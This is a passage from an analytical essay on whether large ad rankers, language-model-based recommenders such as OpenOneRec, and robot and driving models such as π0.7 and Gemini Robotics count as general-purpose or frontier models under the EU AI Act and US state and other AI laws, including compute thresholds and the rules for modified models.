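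The larger ranker might meet the condition about data, because a log of advertising clicks covers a huge range of people and products. But the log records only one kind of behaviour, and the laws don't specify which sort of breadth they mean. The ranker outputs a probability, so it fails the condition about generality, and failing any one condition is enough to exclude it. It probably fails the condition about adaptability too, because the company could retrain it to predict video viewing but could hardly turn it into a tutor or a programmer.

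The state laws require that the developer designed the model for general output, whereas the EU's AI Act requires that the model display generality. This small difference could matter if a company set out to build a ranker and the result unexpectedly had broad abilities, because the EU definition would fit the model and the state definition might not.

The states are also more lenient about internal use. Their laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company that used such a model only internally would not have to publish a transparency report for it. A developer with revenue above $500 million would still have to include the model in its published safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

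The California legislature's choice of scope was at least partly deliberate. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to SB 53 excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. New York's original bill covered models by compute and cost, but the final version adopted California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York therefore seems to have copied its generality requirement from California, and there is no sign that its lawmakers had large recommenders in mind.

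### Texts that would have caught the ranker

The first text of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate website as Assembly bill 6453, had no generality condition. It covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices. The larger ranker exceeds the operations threshold. If the company used the same chips and utilisation as in the GEM estimate, training would take about 99 million GPU-hours. The compute cost would then also exceed $100 million, unless the chips rented for about a dollar an hour or less.

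The bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, and it treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. An advertising company that used GEM's design could have ended up with hundreds of frontier models.

The benefit of this is less clear. The company would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. But all of these duties concerned "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the model that would be a crime. An auditor of an ad ranker would have spent a lot of time checking for abilities it doesn't have, such as designing a virus. The bill suited driving models better, because the crimes it covered included those that require only recklessness or gross negligence. If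 a very large driving policy had driven recklessly and seriously injured 100 people, that might have counted as critical harm. The final law instead lists murder, assault, extortion and theft.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the same two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million, and also had no generality requirement. It would have covered the larger ranker and required the company to be able to shut it down completely. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous.

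President Biden's 2023 executive order is harder to classify. Its reporting duty concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by broad training data and usefulness in many contexts. But until officials wrote detailed technical conditions, the reporting clause applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, it covered the larger ranker. DLA Piper (2025) describes the order as one on foundation models, and a company could have argued that the interim clause had the same limit. The clause also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, in a deliberate attempt to reach narrow models that might be dangerous.

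South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by decree at 10^26 operations. According to the government, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of widespread, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. None of these criteria involves generality, so the larger ranker could qualify if the government judged it advanced and harmful enough.

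| Text | Status | Generality required? | Ranker at 2 × 10^25 | Ranker at 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | In force | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
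| First RAISE text | Replaced | No | Not covered | Covered |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | No | Not covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting clause | Revoked 2025 | Disputable | Not covered | Covered on its literal wording |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | In force | No | Not covered | Possibly covered |

### Is generality a good filter?

The main argument for the generality filter is that it directs the rules at capability. An early analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the models of concern as "highly generalizable" and linked their catastrophic risks to their immense capabilities, giving the example of a model that could help cure a disease or design the next pandemic. A model can do both only if it has learned a great deal that nobody specifically trained it for. Extra compute tends to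 give general models this breadth, but it only makes an ad ranker better at ranking ads. The first RAISE text lacked the filter, and its duties hardly fit narrow models like this.

The main argument against using generality to decide coverage is that nobody has a measure of "significant generality". The European Commission admits that the Act's definition contains no specific criteria, and calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality. It may use benchmarks in future. The states have no equivalent guidance, so developers have to work out what "a wide range" means from the words alone, and the developer with the largest model has the most to gain from a narrow reading.

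The missing measure makes little difference for the rankers in this example, since they would fail any sensible test of generality. It matters much more for models near the boundary, such as recommenders that companies build from language models. The other problem is that a narrow model can be dangerous, and the order reflected this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. A law that covers only general models will miss such a model unless legislators name its field separately.

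From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This required review does not include the definition of "foundation model", which contains the generality test.

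## Recommenders built like language models, or from them

Recommender developers have borrowed from language models to three degrees. Many companies now use the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, but train it only on what their users do. Others also have the transformer write its recommendation as a short code, much as a chatbot writes words. A few start from an already trained language model and teach it to recommend. Their legal status differs because a model's generality depends far more on its training data and outputs than on its design.

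### The same architecture with different data

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of one, and in a recommender it is usually a past event, such as a video the user watched. In a step called attention, the model calculates how much each of the other tokens matters to the one it is processing.

HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit), which Meta researchers published in 2024, flattens what the platform knows about a user into one long sequence of behaviour. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *LazFormer*, credit it with showing that such a model improves steadily with more parameters, longer histories and more compute. But flattening blurs the distinction between different types of information, according to Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *TransRetrieval*. ByteDance's RankMixer instead sorts the information into fixed groups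 and replaces attention with "token mixing", which shuffles parts of the tokens together without any learned parameters. RankMixer therefore isn't strictly a transformer, so a law that picked out transformers would treat it differently from HSTU for no good reason, since the two do the same job.

Zheng and colleagues measured commercial gains from this approach on Alibaba's advertising platform. Their transformer handles the early step that narrows 52 million ads to a shortlist. When they raised its compute from 0.1 to 2 million operations per ad, the share of relevant ads that reached the top 2,000 rose by 19 percentage points. In a live test against the previous system, with the same time limit, it increased platform revenue by 2.53 per cent. The model scores about 40,000 ads for each request, so 2 million operations per ad adds up to 80 billion per request, which is a strong reason to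 keep such models small.

**Phoenix**, the model that ranks the "For You" feed on X, is the easiest of these systems to examine. X published its code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so within a week, according to PPC Land (2026). Engineers ported the transformer from Grok-1, an open language model from Musk's company xAI, and X (2026) calls the result "Grok-based". This makes it sound as if a chatbot reads each post and picks the best ones. The documentation for *Phoenix* describes something much narrower:

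1. The model receives the user's ID and a list of past interactions. Each interaction consists of a post ID, an author ID, what the user did and where in the app it happened. The candidate posts arrive as IDs too.
2. A hash function, which turns any ID into a row number, finds the matching rows in large tables of learned numbers. Phoenix uses two hash functions per ID, so two posts that share a row under one will rarely share a row under the other.
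3. The transformer compares each candidate with the user and the history. Candidates cannot draw on each other, so a post's score does not depend on what else is competing with it.
4. The model outputs 19 probabilities for each candidate, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it or block its author.

A separate program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Likes and reposts raise a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it. The ranker neither takes in nor produces text, so it can't answer questions. In the version X released, its borrowed transformer takes up only 3 megabytes, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for the tables.

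The January release showed the structure of the feed but, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out, not how the algorithm values different content. Researchers who spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubted that the code would help anyone understand how X works. In May, X added a small trained model, a frozen copy from the production version's continuous training. One X document lists four layers for this small model and the other lists two. Both say that the production model is larger, but neither gives the amount of compute used to train it.

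In August X published far more, including the weights for different signals (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). X also said that outside researchers had trained and run the Phoenix scorer themselves (ETV Bharat, *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker*, 2026). It still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them. X's feed therefore uses a general language model alongside the ranker, to screen posts.

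Phoenix clearly fails the generality test, since its 19 predictions all concern how one person will react to one post. LazFormer, a ranker that Alibaba uses in its shops, is a harder case. Li and colleagues first train it by self-supervision to predict the next product in a customer's history, then train it further to predict clicks and purchases. They note that rankers like this have billions of stored parameters. LazFormer may therefore meet both conditions in Recital 98 of the AI Act, on size and on training, even though it is built only for shopping. The Commission's own test more sensibly excludes LazFormer, because it cannot generate language.

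### Writing the recommendation as a code

Phoenix and LazFormer score items that another program has already shortlisted. A generative recommender needs no shortlist, because it generates an identifier for the item it recommends. Google's TIGER, published in 2023, is an early example. OneRec, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, replaces the whole chain of shortlisting and ranking with one generative model.

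A model can't easily write the name of one video among millions, so engineers give each item a semantic ID, a short code that reflects its content. A separate model converts the item into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. The engineers then round the list in stages, using a "codebook" of reference points at each stage.

Suppose two numbers are enough to describe a video. The first codebook contains A = (8, 2) and B = (2, 8), the second contains C = (1, 0) and D = (−1, 0), and the third contains E = (0, 0) and F = (0, 1).

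- A ramen video sits at (9, 3). The nearest point in the first codebook is A, which leaves a remainder of (1, 1). The nearest point to that in the second is C, which leaves (0, 1), and this matches F exactly. The video's code is A-C-F.
- A dumpling video at (9, 2) becomes A-C-E.
- A bread video at (7, 2) becomes A-D-E.
- A football clip at (1, 8) becomes B-D-E.

The three cooking videos all start with A, and the two most alike also share the second letter. So what the model learns about one carries over to the others, including new videos that nobody has watched yet.

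Suppose a user has watched the ramen video, the football clip and the dumpling video. The model takes A C F B D E A C E as input and predicts the next letter, as a language model predicts the next word. Say it gives A a probability of 0.7. After A, it gives C 0.6 and D 0.4. After A and C, it gives F 0.8, and after A and D, it gives E 0.9. The ramen video scores 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34 and the bread video scores 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25. The user has just seen the ramen video, so the platform drops it and shows the bread video. If the model had kept only the most likely letter at each step, it would not have reached the bread video, which is why these systems follow several partial codes at once.

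Kuaishou's codes work the same way, with three stages and 8,192 reference points in each, according to *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec team. That allows about 550 billion codes, although the model has to learn only 24,576 new tokens. Even so, when the team applied its codebooks, built mostly for videos, to Amazon products, more than 30 per cent of the products shared a code with another product.

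Semantic IDs also affect how a regulator would estimate compute. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token fails for recommenders with huge embedding tables, such as Wukong. A model that stores only a few thousand codes has no such tables, so the OneRec team uses the rule for its own models, as a language-model developer would.

Generating codes doesn't make a model general, since the model can output only items from a catalogue. The OneRec team describes such recommenders, including its own earlier ones, as specialists without world knowledge or the ability to follow instructions. A general model ought to benefit from more varied data, but when the team trained TIGER on several kinds of Amazon product at once instead of one at a time, its results got worse by an average of 10.6 per cent.

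Generating recommendations does not clearly work better than scoring them, at least on small public datasets. In the team's results for ten Amazon product categories, TIGER beat HSTU in five and lost in the other five.

### Starting from a language model

For OpenOneRec, the OneRec team started with Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba, and taught it Kuaishou's item codes in several steps:

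1. The team added the codes to Qwen3's vocabulary as new tokens and trained only those tokens, leaving the rest of the model alone.
2. It then trained the whole model on a mixture of user histories, video captions and ordinary text, mostly about science, medicine and code. The ordinary text was there to stop the model forgetting what it already knew.
3. It fine-tuned the model on example instructions, both general and about recommendations.
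4. It had the original Qwen3 act as a teacher, marking the new model's answers to general questions token by token.
5. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the model's suggestions included the right item and 0 otherwise.

The resulting model recommends videos, ads and products. It also responds to typed requests such as "something relaxing", describes an item from its code and explains why an item suits a particular user.

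The offline results are good, but they all come from recorded behaviour, and the report includes no live trial with users. When Kuaishou's largest released model, with 8 billion parameters, suggested 32 videos from a catalogue of 13 million, the list included one the user went on to engage with about 21 per cent of the time. On the Amazon data, OpenOneRec found the customer's next item in its top ten more often than any rival in all ten categories. The team puts the average improvement at 26.8 per cent, though the ten figures in its own table average nearly 30. Unlike TIGER, OpenOneRec improved, by 2.3 per cent, when the team trained it on several product categories together. With a tenth of the training examples, it kept 45 per cent of its performance, against 23 per cent for TIGER.

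**How such models scale.** The team also trained versions with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to find the best way to spend a given amount of compute, C:

best number of parameters ∝ C^0.44
best number of training tokens ∝ C^0.56

The team's formula implies that a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.6 times as much data. For ordinary text, the usual result is that both grow about 3.2 times. The difference is modest and the evidence for it is limited. Every version started from a Qwen3 model that had already learned a lot in earlier training, and the larger ones had probably learned more. The team says that its formula can't fully separate this head start from the effect of size, and that its small number of experiments may have added noise.

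A shortage of data may also explain the mixed results of PLUM, a recommender that Google and YouTube built by training a language model further on user activity. The only account of PLUM used here is a critical one by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meta, in *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*. They report that PLUM's 3-billion-parameter version did not consistently beat the 900-million version, and they acknowledge that the larger model had too little data, but they mainly blame the quality of the data. People click on whatever is at the top of a list and can't click on what the platform never shows them, so a model trained on raw logs learns the platform's past choices along with its users' tastes.

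Their remedy was to link items that go together and then generate artificial histories by moving at random from one linked item to the next. Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then improved predictably as the training data grew to 163 billion tokens. The improvement was in prediction error on the artificial data, so it is weaker evidence about real users than a live test would be. I'm also wary of the "first" in the title, because OpenOneRec's report contains its own scaling law.

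### Whether it stays a general model

The best evidence on this question comes from the OneRec team, which tested its model on general benchmarks at each stage of the later training. The scores below are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter version trained on the larger of two datasets, with the model reasoning before it answers.

| Test | Original Qwen3 | After fine-tuning | After the teacher stage | Final model |
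|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 95.2 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.2 | 51.0 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 72.4 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.8 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 54.8 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 46.7 |

The final model lost a lot of its general knowledge but kept most of its ability in maths, and it can still write code. By any ordinary standard it is a general model, though a worse one than Qwen3. It stayed general because the team worked to keep it that way. Its competition maths score fell by 28 points before the teacher stage recovered most of the loss. That stage also cut the model's accuracy at recommending products by more than a third, until reinforcement learning restored it. A company that only wanted good recommendations might well skip the teacher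 stage, and its model would be less general. The law sets no threshold for how much ability a model has to lose before it stops being general.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train Qwen3 matters more than the compute Kuaishou added. Training an 8-billion-parameter model passes 10^23 FLOP after about 2 trillion tokens. Meta used that many for Llama 2 in 2023, so Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter version very probably passed 10^23 too. It also generates text, which is the other part of the test for a general-purpose model. By the same estimate, the OneRec team's main training run of 130 billion tokens took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Kuaishou would become a provider only if it had used more than a third of the original compute, which is at least 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if Qwen3 did pass 10^23. The later training stages would have to take more than four times as much compute as the main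 run for Kuaishou to exceed that. The recommender is therefore still a general-purpose model, but the provider's duties stay with Alibaba.

A platform that starts from its own language model, by contrast, is already the provider of the original, and its later changes count as part of the same model. If the original used more than 10^25 FLOP, the recommender would seem to inherit the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, even if the platform added very little training. Two companies could do the same engineering and have quite different duties, depending on who trained the language model.

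The state laws are simpler to apply to OpenOneRec. It is arguably a foundation model, since its developers meant it to stay general, but its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Does the resemblance matter for risk?

One view is that a model's risks can't be inferred from its architecture. Phoenix has the same kind of transformer as a chatbot, but it can't explain how to make a nerve agent because it wasn't trained on sentences about chemistry and can't write them. The same is true of TIGER and LazFormer. Their risks come from their role in the feed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue, for example, that a model trained on biased logs will make more biased recommendations, which produce more biased logs for it to learn from. An older recommender could cause the same loop, though they expect language models to amplify it more.

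The opposing view is that a recommender built from a language model is a general model used in a feed, and that the law should treat it as one. The description seems to fit OpenOneRec. Its training data also include profiles of users' ages, searches, purchases and shopping baskets, so, unlike a plain ranker, it combines general ability with detailed personal information. Its developers' general benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following, but not whether it refuses dangerous requests.

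In practice, OpenOneRec adds little danger of the kind frontier AI law addresses, because anyone who wants an 8-billion-parameter model for harmful purposes can download Qwen3, which is better at nearly everything except recommending. The danger would be greater if a platform built its recommender from one of the most capable models. That is difficult to do directly because retrieval has to finish in tens of milliseconds. But a platform could use the large model to train small ones, as Meta does with GEM, and users would then never interact with the general model.

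## Whether robot and driving models with a language model inside are general-purpose

Many robot controllers now contain a language model, often one that a different company trained. Google showed that this could work in July 2023, when it introduced RT-2. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google made RT-2 by taking a model that already handled text and images and training it to output robot movements directly. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola beside photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data, because the model had learned what she looked like from the web.

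A large language model is clearly a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act, but it is less clear whether it remains one after a developer trains it to fold shirts or steer a car.

### How engineers build a VLA

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, and train it further on robot demonstrations or recorded driving. The model also needs a way to output movement.

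A language model can control a robot by writing movements as tokens. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. If a robot's hand can move up to 5 cm left or right at a time, each step is about 0.4 mm, and a move of 1.2 cm to the right is step 158, counting from zero at the far left. The model writes that number where a chatbot would write a word. According to *Human-Centric Foundation Models* (2025), this method preserves the model's grasp of language and images but can be inefficient for humanoid robots, which need far more complex motor commands.

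The other way is to attach a smaller network that produces continuous motion. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters come from Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and 860 million belong to the motion network. This network starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a plan of 50 small movements, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these movements and then switches to a newer plan.

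During training, the developers stop the motion network's corrections from reaching the language model. They instead train the language model on movements written as tokens, so it keeps learning much as it did before.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a vision-language-action model (VLA). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) requires a VLA to be built on at least one large vision or language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) requires only that the model take images and instructions and directly generate control commands, so a small controller trained from scratch could qualify. The legal difficulty in this section arises only for VLAs that contain a large general model.

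### Results on new tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on fixed and mobile two-armed robots, one-armed robots and UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than most of the company's robots. Without extra training for each task, the model made espresso, built boxes, peeled vegetables and changed a bin bag about as well as versions specialised for one job. It also followed sequences of three to six instructions in 14 scenarios, set in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data.

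π0.7's most impressive test result is probably folding shirts on the two-armed UR5e, a robot on which nobody had collected laundry data. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time.

Success rates often exceed 90 per cent on tasks in the training data and fall to between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The robot needed help with longer jobs. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it needed a person to talk it through each step, although the researchers could then train a planner on those instructions to take the person's place. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are new. This matters because *From Intention to Execution* (2025) describes vision-language-action models as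 succeeding without further training when a task closely resembles the training data, down to the type of robot and the position of the camera.

The other prominent models are harder to compare, because their developers measured different things.

| Model | Starting point | Tested on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 (2026) | Gemma 3 | Several one-armed and two-armed robots; dozens of instructions in homes and labs | Often over 90% on seen tasks, 60–80% on unseen ones |
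| Gemini Robotics (March 2025) | Gemini 2.0 | Two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid; 20 varied tasks in its main test without extra training | Over 80% success on half of the 20 tasks |
| Nvidia GR00T N1 (March 2025) | A small Nvidia vision-language model | A real humanoid and several simulated robots | About 77% on the humanoid after training on its tasks, against 46% for an older method |
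| Waymo EMMA (October 2024) | Gemini | Recorded driving: planning a path, finding objects, mapping the road | One model matched or beat separate models for the three jobs |
| Nvidia Alpamayo-R1 (October 2025) | Cosmos-Reason, an Nvidia vision-language model | Simulated driving and road tests | Up to 12% better planning in difficult cases than a version that did not reason in text |

Google and Nvidia have since released newer robot models. The driving results don't include a success rate on unseen tasks because driving researchers mostly measure how far a predicted path strays from a good one, or how often a simulated car leaves the road. EMMA was a research model, and Waymo's researchers tested its planning only on recorded drives, where a bad decision doesn't change what the other cars do next.

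### Is physical control one task or many?

The AI Act requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The best evidence that vision-language-action models (VLAs) do this comes from robot developers' customers. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* that outside companies could fine-tune its latest models for their own machines. Its partners include a company whose driverless wheel loader fills dump trucks in Utah, others in cooking and dairy farming, and a start-up whose robot smooths the rough edges off parts for its own assembly. *Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, contrasts robots like these with older industrial robots, which repeated one weld or one grip inside a shielded cell.

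The opposing argument is that all of this is one skill, moving objects with cameras as a guide. The European Commission gives this reading some support by treating a model that can only play "chess or video games" as narrow, even though a racing game and a strategy game arguably have less in common than folding a towel and folding a shirt.

But the Commission also accepts that text-to-image models may be general-purpose, because they can flexibly produce a wide range of pictures, even though they only make pictures. There is a similar case for a model that turns open-ended instructions into a wide range of movements. π0.7 seems closer to an image model than to a game-playing model, since its users decide what it should do, whereas a game's designer fixes the goal in advance.

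The robot models are weaker on competence. A success rate of 60 to 80 per cent would be poor for a commercial product, though respectable for a first attempt at a task. Physical Intelligence also built its service around fine-tuning. Customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and collect more demonstrations where it fails. If a model needs this for most commercial jobs, it may be adaptable to many tasks but competent at few without it. The Act requires both competence and the ability to fit into a variety of products, and π0.7 meets the second requirement more easily.

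Driving models are easier to classify than robot models. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* lists driving autonomous vehicles, writing code and giving medical advice among the many uses of a foundation model. On that view, driving is a single task. The driving model EMMA finds objects, maps the road and plans a path, but it does all three to drive. A driving model is therefore general-purpose only if the language model inside it can still do other things.

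A model can be large and skilled in one field but still too narrow to count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that this could in principle happen to a frontier model, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines an actual case. ESM3 is a protein model that its developer trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Despite its title, the paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, even though the model could help someone cause harm, and attributes this to both the Act's definition and the Commission's guidelines. A robot model trained only on movement would probably fall into the same gap. Most VLAs differ from ESM3 because they began as models that generate text.

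### Does a VLA generate language?

The Commission's indicative test also includes the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. RT-2 outputs its movements as tokens from a language model's vocabulary, and EMMA outputs the points of its planned path as ordinary text, so both literally generate text. But producing coordinates gives a model none of the abilities that led the Commission to choose language as its criterion, and the Commission excludes models that only do transcription, even though they produce text.

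Some VLAs also write real sentences. π0.7 has a planning version that breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". Its training data include questions about images, video captions and plain text. Alpamayo-R1 writes an explanation of a driving decision before it outputs a path, and Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google released in September 2025, reasons in ordinary language between movements. These models meet the language criterion on any natural reading. The criterion is about what a model can generate, so it shouldn't matter that the finished robot never shows the sentences to anyone.

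Whether these models remain generally capable is a separate question. Kuaishou's OneRec team measured how much mathematics and general knowledge its recommender lost in training, but Ai and colleagues' main experiments all measure what robots do. A regulator would want scores like Kuaishou's for π0.7. If it has kept most of Gemma's knowledge, it is a small language model that can also control robots, but if it can now write only short household instructions, it is much closer to the transcription model.

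Image generation is another possible way to meet the test. When π0.7 runs with "subgoal images", a separate model generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for instance with the gripper closed round a fridge handle. The developers built this image model from BAGEL, an open 14-billion-parameter model that interprets, edits and generates images. It produces a picture from a written instruction and the current camera view, which is fairly close to text-to-image generation. The test applies to each model separately, so one robot could contain a general-purpose image model and a controller that fails the test.

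Law firms disagree about how much weight the test carries. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* treats the compute and language criteria together as creating a rebuttable presumption, so a VLA developer that met both would have to show that its model was narrow. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" is undefined, which leaves a lot of room for such an argument. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers* warns that the threshold may catch specialised systems whose developers never thought of them as general-purpose, and expects litigation over which models qualify.

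No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a robot or driving model. On the evidence above, there is a strong case that Gemini Robotics 1.5 is general-purpose, because Google built it on a general model and it still reasons in language. π0.7 could be classified either way. A driving policy that outputs only a path is outside the definition, and so is Alpamayo-R1 unless it can use language for more than explaining its driving.

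### Whose compute counts?

Training the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took an estimated 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the 10^23 threshold. This estimate uses Google's reported figure of about 4 trillion training tokens and assumes six FLOP per parameter per token. It excludes the model's image-processing part and later fine-tuning, which would add to the total.

The table applies the Commission's one-third rule for modified models to three cases. The first two use an assumed 2 × 10^23 FLOP of robot training, roughly twice the upper estimate for GR00T N1.

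| Starting model | Its training compute | A third of that | Robot training | Does the modifier pass the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large general model (hypothetical) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 (assumed) | No: 0.4% of the original |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | About 9.6 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 (assumed) | Yes: about 210% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (OpenVLA) | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 | At most 2.4 × 10^22 | No: at most 29% |

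The same robot training therefore makes a company a provider when it starts with a small model but not when it starts with a large one. In the hypothetical case, the company would have to do about 80 times as much robot training before the rule applied. In the other two cases, the rule may not apply at all, because it covers changes to general-purpose models and the starting model may be below 10^23. A regulator would then have to decide whether the robot company's own model was general-purpose, and whether to count the compute used to train the starting model towards its total.

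Physical Intelligence has not published π0.7's training compute, but it could plausibly have exceeded a third of Gemma's. That third is 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which a 5-billion-parameter model uses after training on about a trillion tokens. If each training example had 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, a trillion tokens would be about a billion examples, or 6,000 hours of robot recordings at 50 examples a second. Generalist's dataset was more than 40 times that size in 2025.

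Compute is also an odd measure of change here. The European Commission says a modifier should take on a provider's duties when its work significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (as the AI Act defines it), and uses the one-third figure as an indicator of such a change. Teaching a language model to move a robot arm greatly changes its capabilities, yet it can take less than one per cent of the original compute. The Commission also reasons that the original provider can't foresee how a very large modification will affect risk. But a chatbot's developer may also not foresee what happens when a customer connects the model to a robot arm, even if that takes little extra training.

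Most of this does not apply to Google's own robot models, because Google is already the provider of Gemini. The same is true of a platform that builds a recommender from its own language model. If the underlying Gemini model passed 10^25 FLOP, Gemini Robotics is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its robot training made it too narrow to be general-purpose.

Nvidia built Alpamayo-R1 from its Cosmos-Reason model, which it had made by further training a vision-language model from Alibaba. A carmaker can now fine-tune Alpamayo-R1. Each company compares its own training with the model it received, so a model could change a great deal in total without any one company passing the limit.

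Physical Intelligence's new service raises the question of who counts as the model's modifier. Customers upload data and start the fine-tuning, but it runs on Physical Intelligence's computers, and customers use the finished model through its servers. The European Commission notes that control over a model's weights (its learned parameters) may be an important factor in such cases. Physical Intelligence may therefore count as the modifier of its own model, with the customer responsible only for the robot built around it. The announcement mentions early users in Japan, Switzerland and the United States, all outside the EU. The EU rules will apply once the company offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

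Under the state laws, only a vision-language-action model (VLA) made from a company's own frontier model is likely to pass 10^26 operations, since the compute used for later modifications is added to that of the original training run. The company could still argue that it designed the robot version to move things, which is not obviously "generality of output".

### What the developers test

Developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Neither has a category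 for robots that injure people, so a VLA could pass every test in both and still be physically dangerous to people nearby.

Google DeepMind's March 2025 report on Gemini Robotics describes a separate set of checks, which mostly concern whether the models can recognise danger:

- **Harmful text.** The developers relied on Gemini's existing training against content such as hate speech.
- **Unfair guesses about people.** A robot model can point at things in a picture, so someone could ask it to point at the rudest person in a room. After further training, it refused such requests 96 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent.
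- **Common-sense danger.** A benchmark called ASIMOV asks whether an action in a given scene would be unsafe. Some of its questions come from hospital records of real injuries.

The report leaves collisions, excessive force and balance to separate controllers on each robot. This is sensible because engineers have much better methods for those problems than asking a language model. But a high ASIMOV score shows only that a model can identify a hazard when asked, and a robot using that model could still leave a knife at the edge of a table.

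Ai and colleagues report success rates, speed and how well the robot follows instructions, but none of their main experiments tests whether it refuses dangerous instructions. Some of their results make such a test more important. In one experiment, they told the robot to reverse a habit from its training data by putting dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the container for dishes, and π0.7 did this much more reliably than earlier models. The model follows instructions better, but this also means that the robot's training habits offer less protection against harmful requests.

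A robot company also can't safely rely on tests of the original language model. Researchers have found since 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, so a vision-language-action (VLA) model may be less cautious than the language model it came from. If the company's training is below the one-third limit, the EU's general-purpose rules don't require it to test the model again.

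## EU platform law: duties that follow audience size

An advertising ranker trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is outside the frontier AI laws of the EU and the US states because it isn't general. In the EU, the service that uses the ranker can still fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. The DSA's heaviest duties depend on the size of the service's audience. The ranker's owner would have the same DSA duties whether training took 10^19 FLOP or 10^26.

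### The 45-million threshold

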